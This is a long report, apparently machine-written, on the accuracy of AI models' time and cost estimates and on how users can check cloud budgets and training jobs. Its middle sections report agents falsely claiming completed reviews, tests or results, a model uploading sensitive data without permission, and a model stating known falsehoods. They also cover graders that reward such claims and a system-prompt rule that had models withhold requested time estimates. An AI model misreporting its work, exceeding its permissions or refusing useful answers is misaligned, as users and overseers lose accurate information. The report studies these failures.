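"I don't know" scores 0 in every row. Suppose a test asks for 100 prices, and a model knows 60 of them and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it can expect 70 right and 30 wrong. Under usual grading it gets 70 points, and an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 gets 60. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesser gets −20 and the other model still gets 60.

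### Objections and other causes

This argument shows which behaviour gets the best score, but not how much this scoring contributes to fabrication in real products. Developers don't necessarily train on the benchmarks they publish scores for, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it guessed less.

The rule also works only if models can accurately estimate their chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating this chance, and the narrow ranges in FermiEval are consistent with that. Under the 3-point penalty, a model that estimates a 90% chance of being right but is right 60% of the time would lose an average of 0.6 points per answer, although its estimate implies a gain of 0.6.

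Costs and durations also fit the rule poorly because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, their scheme ignores the size of an error. A price that is $1 too high counts the same as one that is ten times too high. A rough figure that the assistant clearly labels as a guess can also be more useful for a budget than "I don't know".

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. That could help explain why Gemini invented team prices in CostBench's test, though CostBench did not investigate the cause.

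If a model reports a test it never ran, the claim cannot turn out to be right, so the model's expected score depends on how likely the grader is to accept it. Suppose an accepted claim earns one point, a rejected one loses three and an honest admission earns nothing. Inventing a test then gives a higher expected score than honesty if the grader accepts such claims more than 75% of the time. A grader that reads only the final answer may well accept them that often. One that also checks the log of commands should catch most of them, which is why Smyth and colleagues stress the evidence that graders can see.

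Smyth and colleagues also suggest a cause that doesn't depend on a grader accepting false reports. If the jobs in training were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training would not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on longer or more tedious jobs. They did not test this either.

Human preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer fluent, confident ones, so a model may learn to sound certain. Some errors arise before any grading. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A small vendor's price may be just as rare in that text.

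### False reports by current models

Some newer models are much better than o3 at admitting that they lack a tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It describes a test with prompts that called for abilities the model didn't have. Mythos Preview avoided making things up on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often invented commands and results as if they had run a real program, while Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool.

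Another system card reports similar progress in describing code. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the card also covers Mythos 5's faults in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) recounts six recurring faults that Anthropic found in 886 internal sessions, including skipping checks that needed almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

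Progress has not been steady across models. In July, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false.

OpenAI's published rates cover other misbehaviour as well as invented results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 internal coding tasks. These actions included inventing research results and uploading sensitive data without permission, so the rate of invented results alone must be lower. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000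 such tasks.

Rates are much higher in tests that compare an agent's final report with its log. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, in which agents review a set of files, for example to decide whether a payments program is ready for release. They ran each of 12 models on five such jobs, usually 20 times per job. A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The table shows the results for five of the models.

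| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| *All 12 models* | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The study's headline figure is that 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading. This combines the last two columns and excludes runs in which the agent opened every file. For invented work, the more relevant figure is 36%, the share of all runs in which an agent explicitly claimed a full review it had not done.

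The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Using subagents did not make the agents' reports honest. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required agents to delegate or forbade it. Agents were more likely to open every file when they had to delegate, but when gaps remained, each model failed to disclose them in at least 83% of cases.

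OpenAI had tried to correct o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because skipping files in a job the model could finish is different from lacking a tool the job requires.

The choice of jobs also partly explains the high rates. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that agents working on small repositories rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most of the 14 set-ups never did so in 12 runs. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a substantial problem, since an agent that did this 20% of the time would still have a 7% chance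 of never doing it in 12 runs.

The counts also depend on how overclaiming is defined. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) dropped two of its 15 provisional cases after review. One of the 13 it kept was a message with an opening claim that both functions were finished, followed by an admission that the tests failed because a software package was missing.

Agents in other studies also made false reports about tests and scores. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built and improved other agents. In four reports, they claimed that code worked or that they had verified it, although the code had never run in its final form. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure, so admissions of failure were more reliable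 than claims of success in this test.

The best evidence on everyday work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared each of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the record of the work before it. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

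Invented numbers are probably a minority of such claims. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 11 misreported a quantity, 13 misdescribed an action and 21 misreported the outcome of a check. But users may notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong figure, so this set could understate the share of false numbers. No published study appears to give a separate rate for invented timings.

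Some of the false claims resembled Sakana's error more than o3's. One agent measured a plugin's start-up time at 19 milliseconds, then assured the user that the program would start without hanging. The test had used a stand-in for the real program, which hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the old version.

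Yang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find the false claims by comparing reports with the records. It caught 60% of them when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, and 87% when given a procedure based on the patterns they had found. With the procedure, the share of its flags that were wrong also fell from 21% to about 9%.

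## Claude Code's instruction not to give time estimates

From autumn 2025 until at least early 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code not to predict how long work would take. The instruction was in the system prompt, the text a harness puts before the user's first message. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, as *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* points out, so this history comes from copies users made.

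Users can read Claude Code's instructions in the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers, as Zechner (2025) shows, or in the program's code. Piebald, which makes software for developers, extracts the text from the code at each release and keeps a list of changes.

| Date or version | Instruction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0.43, autumn 2025 | New section called "Planning without timelines" | Piebald |
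| Version 2.0.56 | Added note: never include time estimates with options or plans | Piebald |
| 9 December 2025 | Plan in steps, without timelines like "this will take 2-3 weeks" | *Claude Code System Prompt* |
| Early 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Avoid giving time estimates or predictions for how long tasks will take" | *Claude Code CLI System Prompt* |
| Version 2.1.114, 17 April 2026 | No entry on time estimates | Piebald |

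The December wording applied to plans and left scheduling to the user. The 2026 wording covered both Claude's own work and users' projects. An undated copy has "Never" instead of "Avoid" and prohibits phrases such as "this is a quick fix".

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reason for the instruction. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, because they often list things a model used to do. By that reasoning, Claude Code had probably been giving timelines that users found wrong or unhelpful.

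### Whether it still applies

The instruction had probably been removed by 17 April 2026. Piebald's list of every part of the prompt on that day has no entry for time estimates. It also has none for three other instructions in the early 2026 copy, which were about reading code before changing it, creating few new files and handling a blocked approach. Anthropic therefore seems to have been shortening the prompt generally rather than changing its mind about estimates. However, the list describes each part only briefly, so one of them could still contain a sentence about time.

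Anthropic later made much larger cuts to Claude Code's prompt. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. According to Willison's notes on a talk with Claude Code's staff, lists of prohibitions can worsen the newest models' results. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes a user's capture of the prompts, in which Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the short version, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still had the full one. None of these sources mentions the instruction not to give time estimates.

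In mid-2026, users were still getting estimates of hours or weeks for work that took a few minutes. This is consistent with the instruction having been removed, though models can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in their prompt. Users who want the instruction back can add it to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads.

### Questions about Claude's own prices

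Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps in *System Prompts*, and they contain a similar instruction about money. Under the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, Claude should answer questions about its price or message limits by saying it doesn't know and referring the user to Anthropic's support site. Willison quotes almost the same sentence from the Claude 4 prompt, so the instruction dates back to at least May 2025.

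The instruction about prices does users little harm, because Anthropic sets the prices and can keep its own pages up to date. But nobody publishes how long an agent will take to repair a particular program, so a user who gets no time estimate from Claude Code has no obvious place to find one.

The same prompt also tells Claude to use its tools to find missing information instead of asking the user to look it up, so the price instruction is an exception. With web search on, Claude could check the current price. Anthropic doesn't explain the exception. One possible reason is that a company may have to pay when its own chatbot gives a customer wrong price information, as Air Canada did.

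The instruction applies only in Anthropic's apps. Another company's product built on Claude won't have it unless that company adds it.

### For and against withholding estimates

The main argument for withholding estimates is that people act on them. A manager who hears "three to four weeks" may drop a feature, hire a contractor or promise a customer a date. If the agent then finishes in an afternoon, the manager would have been better off without the estimate. A warning that the figure is rough may not help much, since people tend to remember only the number.

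A wrong estimate can also affect the agent's choices. An agent that wrongly expects the next step to take a week may stop to ask for permission, or make a small repair where the user wanted a thorough one. An instruction not to state estimates doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still act on an estimate it never mentions. The instruction may make the problem harder to spot, since the user no longer sees the estimate that led to the decision.

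The argument for giving estimates is that people have to schedule and budget. The December prompt told Claude to "let users decide scheduling", but users can't schedule work without some idea of how long it will take. If Claude doesn't give an estimate, they have to guess. Developers who know the code may guess better than Claude, as they did in Anthropic's ticket test, but users who can't read the code probably won't.

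Fable 5.1's estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.6. That is too inaccurate for booking a meeting, but an estimate that rough can still help a user decide whether to wait or come back tomorrow. The early 2026 wording of the instruction also treated Claude's running time and people's working time alike, although models make different errors when estimating the two.

### An experiment with deadlines

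Time estimates matter more when an agent believes it is short of time. In April 2026, *Claude Code in a Crunch* (subaud, 2026) tested how a deadline affects Claude Code's work on three small programming tasks: a URL shortener, a program for reading tables, and a request rate limiter. Each task had six or seven required features.

For each task, subaud told one agent that there was no rush and another that the work was urgent, with a customer demonstration the next morning. For the address shortener, a third agent got the deadline and four quality rules, such as never dropping features. That made seven programs, and subaud ran everything twice, for fourteen in total. Every agent gave a time estimate. A separate AI agent then scored the programs without knowing which agents had a deadline.

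| Task | Condition | Estimate | Actual time (runs 1 and 2) | Score out of 10 (runs 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address shortener | No rush | 25–30 minutes | 110 s, 63 s | 9, 8 |
| Address shortener | Deadline | 25–30 minutes | 85 s, 300 s | 5.5, 5.5 |
| Table reader | No rush | 25–35 minutes | 103 s, 384 s | 8.3, 8.8 |
| Table reader | Deadline | 25–35 minutes | 103 s, 720 s | 7, 6.5 |
| Rate limiter | No rush | 35–45 minutes | 164 s, 240 s | 8.7, 9 |
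| Rate limiter | Deadline | 25–30 minutes | 88 s, 420 s | 7.5, 8.2 |

subaud describes the estimates as 5 to 20 times too high, but the times in the table give a wider range, from about 2 to 29. The estimates barely varied, while the actual times differed by a factor of 11.

The programs written under a deadline scored lower in all six comparisons. If the deadline made no difference, that would happen only about 1.6% of the time. The deadline did not reliably make the agents faster. In the second run, the agents with a deadline took roughly two to five times as long as those without one.

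The address shortener written with the four quality rules scored 7.75 and 8.75 in the two runs. subaud calls it the cleanest version both times, but the version written without a rush scored 9 in the first run.

The experiment doesn't show that bad time estimates caused the worse code. An agent's estimates are always wrong, subaud suggests, so it can't tell whether a deadline is tight. But the agents expected to need less than an hour, and the demonstration was the next morning, so even by their own estimates they had plenty of time. The urgent wording is a more likely cause. A test of subaud's explanation would have to give some agents the same deadline plus an accurate figure for how long such tasks take.

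This was also one person's test of three small tasks, with an unnamed model and a single AI reviewer. At least one of the reviewer's findings is doubtful. An agent with a deadline reported that its table reader met all six requirements, and subaud calls this provably false because the program didn't let a table cell continue on the next line. But the requirement was to support multi-line cells "using `<br>` or similar", and the program supported `<br>`, the code for a line break.

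### Giving the agent a clock

A harness can give the agent better information about time instead of forbidding estimates. The December 2025 prompt in *Claude Code System Prompt* included the date but not the time of day. It also mentioned hooks, commands that a user can set to run automatically at events such as a tool call. A hook could add a line like "14 minutes since the start; last command took 3 seconds" to each turn.

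The clock would add few tokens. If the line is 20 tokens long and the job takes 50 steps, the agent reads about 25,500 extra tokens, counting rereading. That would add 0.6% to the roughly 4.2 million input tokens that the job in the earlier token example would use over 50 steps.

Durations on tool results help with a different problem, which is telling a slow program from a frozen one. Suppose a database import normally takes four minutes, and an agent sees no output after 30 seconds. Without a record of earlier imports, the agent may decide that the program has frozen and stop it. If earlier results show that each import took four minutes, it has a reason to wait.

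A clock alone helps an agent measure time more than predict it. With a tool that reports elapsed time, the agents in AgentTime's August test almost always correctly reported how long a finished task had taken. To predict how long the next task will take, an agent also needs a record of similar ones. The harness could save each task's description and duration in a file and show the agent the latest entries before it gives an estimate. The record would also reflect speed gains as models improve, unlike a fixed instruction such as "divide your estimates by four."

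In version 2.1.75 of Claude Code, Anthropic added last-modified timestamps to the agent's memory files so that Claude can judge which notes are still current.

A model that is given the current time may still not use it well. Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, using conversations that cover 76 scenarios in which information goes out of date at different speeds. For example, if an agent has looked up the price of a spare cloud machine and the user asks about it again ten seconds later, the agent can repeat the price, but after a day it should look again. A country's area doesn't need a second search. The researchers asked people whether the agent should use its tool again or answer directly, and compared the models' choices with people's answers.

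Without timestamps, the models agreed with people in about half of cases, which is roughly chance. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Prompting the models to pay attention to time helped most of them little further, but additional training on such decisions worked better.

The scores measure agreement with people's preferences, which may differ from the best decision. A second search burdens some users much more than others. The models are also older than Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and Astra stayed close to requested working times when it had a clock. The results still suggest that a developer who adds timestamps should check whether the agent's decisions improve.

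### What the companies say about uncertainty

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says Claude should admit when it doesn't know something and avoid sounding more or less certain than it is. It also treats needless refusals and vague answers as real drawbacks. A company that builds a product on Claude may restrict what Claude does there, but by default Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

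The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Versions from 2025 add a rule of thumb that a model should mention its uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does.

The December 2025 instruction is compatible with both documents, because neither requires a model to put unrequested dates in a plan. The broader wording from 2026 is harder to reconcile with them if Claude applies it when a user asks directly how long a job will take. A calibrated answer, such as "probably half an hour, but it could be ten minutes or well over an hour", gives the user more information than a refusal without overstating how certain the estimate is.

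OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, so refusing is better when the estimate would probably be wrong. But a time range is much more likely to be right than an exact figure. Under this ranking, refusing every time estimate therefore makes sense only if the model can't give a range that is both reliable and narrow enough to use. Some models in 2025 may have been unable to do that, and models still can't for some jobs.

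The price instruction tells Claude to say it doesn't know and to name a better source, which is close to what the constitution asks for. The captured time instructions don't tell Claude to explain why an estimate is missing, so a user who gets a plan without durations can't tell whether Claude has no idea how long the work will take or has an estimate it isn't allowed to give.

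## Checking a figure before acting on it

An assistant's answer gives the user little help in deciding whether to check a figure in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from language models and estimate how likely each one was to be correct. When the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones, they found that people reading ordinary explanations had given the right answer the higher probability about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

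Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A page of cost calculations may therefore be more convincing than a single number without being more reliable. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". Their judgements were more accurate when the researchers counted only the cases where such wording matched the model's internal confidence.

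People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, partly because of the study's design. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right, which is less than someone used to a usually accurate chatbot would expect.

Experience with an assistant helps only if people find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an AI assistant and then answer those again. Some got an assistant that argued for the right answers, and others got one that argued for the wrong ones. When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful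 one 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that a history of good advice made no difference.

Someone who asks for a cost estimate usually gets no feedback on it until the bill arrives, and may never compare the bill with the estimate. An assistant's good record can also mislead people. In the first experiment, assistants that had been right four times in a row could still persuade people of a wrong answer the fifth time.

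Many people don't check even when checking is easy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button on the same page. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Some people always checked and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer.

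In the same experiment, people who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search could easily lead back to the same mistake. The result is therefore not a reason to avoid checking a provider's own price page.

### Exact-looking numbers

A cost of $483.17 may seem better supported than "about $500". The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes an experiment in which people thought an adviser was more confident when the adviser gave an answer like 20.85 miles instead of 21 miles.

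This effect may depend on who gives the number. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asked them to guess what the shop had paid for it. When the shop gave the price, guesses were closer to an exact price ($4.70 below $29.75) than to a round one ($8.20 below $30). When a computer program gave the price, guesses were $8.10 below the exact price and $7.60 below the round one, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and Schwarz's explanation is that people expect a person, but not a program, to choose a level of detail for a reason.

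*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) found that people responded better to information from AI when its numbers were precise. The study predates ChatGPT, and chatbots write like people, so it doesn't settle how people treat a chatbot's figures. But it suggests that extra digits can make an assistant's figure more persuasive. Those digits aren't evidence of accuracy, since $483.17 could be an exact hourly rate multiplied by a guessed number of hours.

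### Six checks on a training estimate

In the example at the start of this report, an assistant estimated that a training job would take 20 hours on a $24-an-hour server and cost $480. A user could check that estimate in six steps, roughly in order of effort:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask where each input came from | Guesses presented as facts | Invented sources, unless the user opens them |
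| Open the provider's price page | Old prices, wrong region or terms | Wrong quantities |
| Redo the arithmetic in code | Slips in multiplication and units | Wrong or missing inputs |
| Vary the least certain input | Whether an error there would change the decision | Costs that nobody listed |
| Run a small trial | Wrong speed, start-up time, crashes | Problems that appear later in the job |
| Set a limit | Spending above the budget | Charges outside the limit, or reported late |

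The user should first ask the assistant for a source they can open, such as the training settings or a log. The user can calculate the number of steps from the settings. For example, 5.76 million training examples, read twice in batches of 64, make 180,000 steps. A claim that 100 steps took 40 seconds needs a log to support it, and without one the user should treat the speed as unknown. Asking the assistant whether it is sure adds little, since o3 defended calculations it had never run.

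On the price page, the machine, region and rental terms all have to match. Suppose they do, and the page confirms the $24. The user can then put the calculation into a few lines of code, with a note of where each input came from:

```
price_per_hour = 24.00     # provider's price page, today
steps = 180_000            # training settings
seconds_per_step = 0.40    # assistant's claim, no log

hours = steps * seconds_per_step / 3600
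print(hours, hours * price_per_hour)    # 20.0 480.0
```

The arithmetic is correct here, but even providers make mistakes. AWS's *Cost*, a page of sample budgets for chatbots and agents, multiplies one processor by 5 seconds and 100 conversations and gets 125 processor-seconds a day instead of 500. The final cost is still about right, because the next step uses 0.14 hours, which is roughly 500 seconds. The introduction also prices a simple chatbot without access to documents at around $200 a month, but the itemised table for such a chatbot comes to $17. The $200 may be a misprint for $20.

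Changing one input at a time shows which one affects the total most. The job costs $240 at 0.2 seconds per step and $960 at 0.8 seconds, while a 10% error in the price changes the total by only $48. The speed is therefore the input to measure, unless the company would run the job even at $960.

In other budgets, the obvious input hardly matters. One of AWS's samples is an agent that answers 100 questions a day using a company's documents:

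| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Search index for the documents | $691.20 |
| Content filters | $96.90 |
| Language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $24.30 |
| Everything else | $8.21 |
| **Total** | **$820.61** |

An estimate that covered only the model's tokens would come to 3% of the total. Doubling the number of questions would raise the total by only about 15%, because the index has a minimum charge even if nobody asks anything.

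### The trial run

Suppose the company runs 1% of the training, or 1,800 steps, in 12 minutes. That is 0.4 seconds per step, which seems to confirm the assistant's estimate of 20 hours. But running 2% takes 22 minutes, less than the 24 expected at that rate.

The second 1% added 10 minutes, so the other 2 minutes of the first trial were start-up time, such as loading the program and the data. The whole job needs that start-up only once:

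total time = 2 + 100 × 10 = 1,002 minutes, or about 16.7 hours.

| Method | Calculation | Time | Cost at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial times 100 | 100 × 12 minutes | 20.0 hours | $480 |
| Second trial times 50 | 50 × 22 minutes | 18.3 hours | $440 |
| Start-up counted once | 2 + 100 × 10 minutes | 16.7 hours | $401 |

Multiplying the first trial by 100 counts the start-up 100 times, which adds 3.3 hours and $79 to the estimate. Two separate trials would take 34 minutes and cost $13.60, while a single run that logs the time at 1% and again at 2% gives the same information in 22 minutes for $8.80.

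A small delay can distort an estimate based on two readings this close together. If a busy network had delayed the second reading by a minute, each 1% would seem to take 11 minutes and the whole job 18.4 hours. With readings at 1% and 5%, a one-minute delay in the second would shift the total by only about 25 minutes.

The 5% reading also shows whether the job is running at a steady pace. If it is, 5% should take 52 minutes. If it takes 65 minutes, the job is slowing down and the total will probably be well over 16.7 hours.

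### When a straight line fails

The projection assumes that the rest of the job will run like the trial. The order of the data alone can make that assumption wrong. If the smallest files come first, the first 1% will be unusually quick, so a trial on a random sample is safer.

Some work grows faster than the data. A program that finds duplicates by comparing every record with every other makes about 10,000 times as many comparisons on the full data as on 1% of it. If the comparisons take one minute in the trial, they take about seven days in the full job, but multiplying the trial time by 100 gives an estimate of only 100 minutes. Agents that reread a growing log have a milder version of the same problem.

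A trial of 2% of the job can't reveal other problems that appear only later. The provider may take back a spot machine halfway through, a disk may fill up at 60%, or the program may run a long test at the end. A trial on one chip also doesn't show how fast eight will run together.

For a service with users, the amount of work is also uncertain. AWS's *LLM Inference Hosting Decision Tool*, a calculator for the cost of running language models, warns that demand in production is often 10 to 20 times that of the prototype. A trial with five colleagues could measure the cost per question accurately and still lead to a monthly estimate that is a tenth of the actual bill.

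### Limits on spending

For the training job, the simplest limit is a timer that shuts down the server after 20 hours. That leaves a margin of about 20% over the projected time and caps the rent at $480. The timer has to stop the server, not just the program, because an idle server costs as much as a busy one. The program should also save its progress regularly, or a run that stops at 95% will have to start again.

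Budget alerts are weaker protection. AWS warns that spending may pass the threshold before the alert goes out, because its billing data lags behind use. The data updates roughly every 8 to 12 hours, according to AWS Study Group's *Create Cost Budget*, a training exercise. In 12 hours, the server in the example would cost $288, and the job would be more than two-thirds finished.

A customer can also have AWS act on a budget by restricting permissions or stopping particular machines, either automatically or after somebody approves, according to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*. But AWS notes that Auto Scaling, a service that keeps a set number of machines running, will restart or replace a machine that a budget action has stopped, unless a second action removes its permission to do so.

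The Budget Controls for AWS add-on sends an email at 80% of the budget and acts at 90%, according to AWS. On a $480 budget, the remaining 10% pays for two hours of the server, so the add-on would act too late if its billing data were eight hours old. The same margin would be ample on a $50,000 monthly budget with steady spending.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a stricter tool, a cap that pauses a service for the rest of the month once its estimated cost passes the limit. It covers four services, including the Gemini API, and each cap applies to one service in one project. This helps against an agent that makes thousands of unexpected calls to Gemini. But the cap doesn't pause running machines or storage, so a rented server like the one in the example would still cost $24 an hour.

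Even for the services it covers, the cap is approximate. Requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for them and for anything else spent before the cap takes effect. Google therefore suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. Where Google estimates costs from list prices, a customer with a large discount may also hit the cap early. If someone lifts the cap manually, it won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount.

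### Amazon's 2024 workflow

Software can carry out several of these checks itself. Randy D (2024), in *Estimating AWS workload cost with GenAI*, describes a workflow for estimating cloud bills. Randy D, who designs cloud systems for Amazon's customers, built it around Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that is now long out of date. The workflow divides the job into small steps:

1. Claude reads a description of the planned system and lists the AWS services it needs.
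2. A web search finds the price page for each service, and a program copies the text.
3. Claude lists the inputs that the price depends on, such as the number of requests.
4. Claude looks for those inputs in the description and estimates any that are missing.
5. Claude writes out each unit price and quantity, with its confidence in the estimate.
6. Claude scores the draft, and a program puts the items into a spreadsheet, which does the arithmetic.

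The model doesn't need to recall prices or do arithmetic. It contributes mainly in the fourth step, which converts a statement like "1,000 visitors a day" into a number of billable operations. The largest errors can also occur in this step, because the description may not contain enough information to determine that number.

Randy D compared the results with earlier manual estimates and found that they roughly agreed. The workflow also caught some items that the manual estimates had missed. Randy D gives no error rate and did not compare the results with actual bills, so this is one user's impression. Manual estimates can also be wrong about usage.

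A person can use the confidence labels to decide which lines to check first. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends this use and advises against treating confidence as proof. It found that rewording a request for confidence can change the score enough to alter a decision based on a threshold, and that a model asked several times can repeat the same mistake confidently. Having Claude score its own draft is therefore a weaker check than opening the price page.

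### Live prices and wrong quantities

AI assistants can look up cloud prices without a web search. AWS offers its price list through an interface that programs can query, and in July 2025 it released a connector that lets assistants such as Claude use that interface (AWS, 2025). The connector uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. Glama's *OpenCloudCosts MCP* describes a similar tool that covers AWS, Google Cloud and Azure.

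These tools provide current prices, but the assistant still has to look up the right product. AWS warns that it can't guarantee assistants will always set the search filters correctly or find the cheapest option.

The assistant also has to supply the right quantity. In AWS's demonstration, a user asks what it would cost to send 100 million messages a month through SQS, a service that passes messages between programs. The assistant finds the current price of $0.40 per million requests, subtracts the free first million and answers $39.60.

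That treats each message as one request. But AWS counts every action as a request, and a program normally has to send a message, receive it and delete it. The program can also handle up to ten messages in one request, which lowers the bill:

| Assumption | Requests | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One request per message (the assistant's answer) | 100 million | $39.60 |
| Send, receive and delete each message separately | 300 million | $119.60 |
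| Send, receive and delete in batches of ten | 30 million | $11.60 |

The price is the same in all three rows, but the highest cost is ten times the lowest. The assistant could have avoided the error by stating its assumption or asking how the program handles messages. The customer could also check the estimate by sending 10,000 messages and seeing how many requests AWS counts.

AWS gives no error rate for its connector, and no published test appears to show how much live prices improve an estimate of a whole bill. CostBench suggests the benefit is limited, because even with search, Gemini got far more monthly prices right than team totals.

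Besides giving a price, a more complete system could run the first 2% of the job, project the total and ask for approval if it is above a set amount. It could then start the job with a timer and record the final cost. After enough jobs, it could use the past errors from those records to correct its ranges.

Such a system should also avoid false precision. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) tests a method that makes each claim in an answer only as specific as the evidence allows. For the training job, this might mean "a few hundred dollars" before the trial and "about $400" after it. The paper also warns that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy, so the answer should be no vaguer than the evidence requires.

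### How much checking a decision deserves

Checking takes time and money too. A check is worth making if

chance that it prevents a loss × size of that loss > cost of the check.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training job would take five times as long as the assistant predicted. It would then cost $2,400, which is $1,920 more than planned. If a trial would reveal this in time, the trial is worth up to $192 on average. It costs $8.80 plus some of an engineer's time, so it is clearly worthwhile. With a timer that limits the rent to $480, the company could lose much less, so the trial would be worth less.

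Users rarely know the chance of an error, so a rougher rule is more practical. Multiply the estimate by three and ask whether the decision would stay the same. Three is a reasonable starting point because Claude Fable 5.1's time forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6, and two moderate mistakes in a cloud estimate can produce a threefold error. It is not a worst case, since some errors in these tests were far larger. How much to check then depends on the possible loss and on how easily the user can back out:

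| | Easy to stop or undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | Use the figure and watch the first results | Open the price page and read the terms |
| **Large loss** | Run a trial and set a limit | Find evidence for every input and get a written quote |

A wrong estimate can cause losses other than money. An agent's forecast that a repair will take an hour needs little checking if the user can come back later, but it needs a trial or a generous margin if the user is about to promise a customer that the repair will be live by noon.

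The terms of a purchase can also change how much checking it needs. If the company rents the server on demand at $24 an hour, it can stop at any time, so a wrong estimate need not cost much. If it reserves the same server for a year at half the price, it commits to about $105,000 whether or not it uses the server. The company can confirm the discount on the provider's page in a minute, but it also needs good evidence that it will use the server for at least half the year, because below that, renting on demand would be cheaper.
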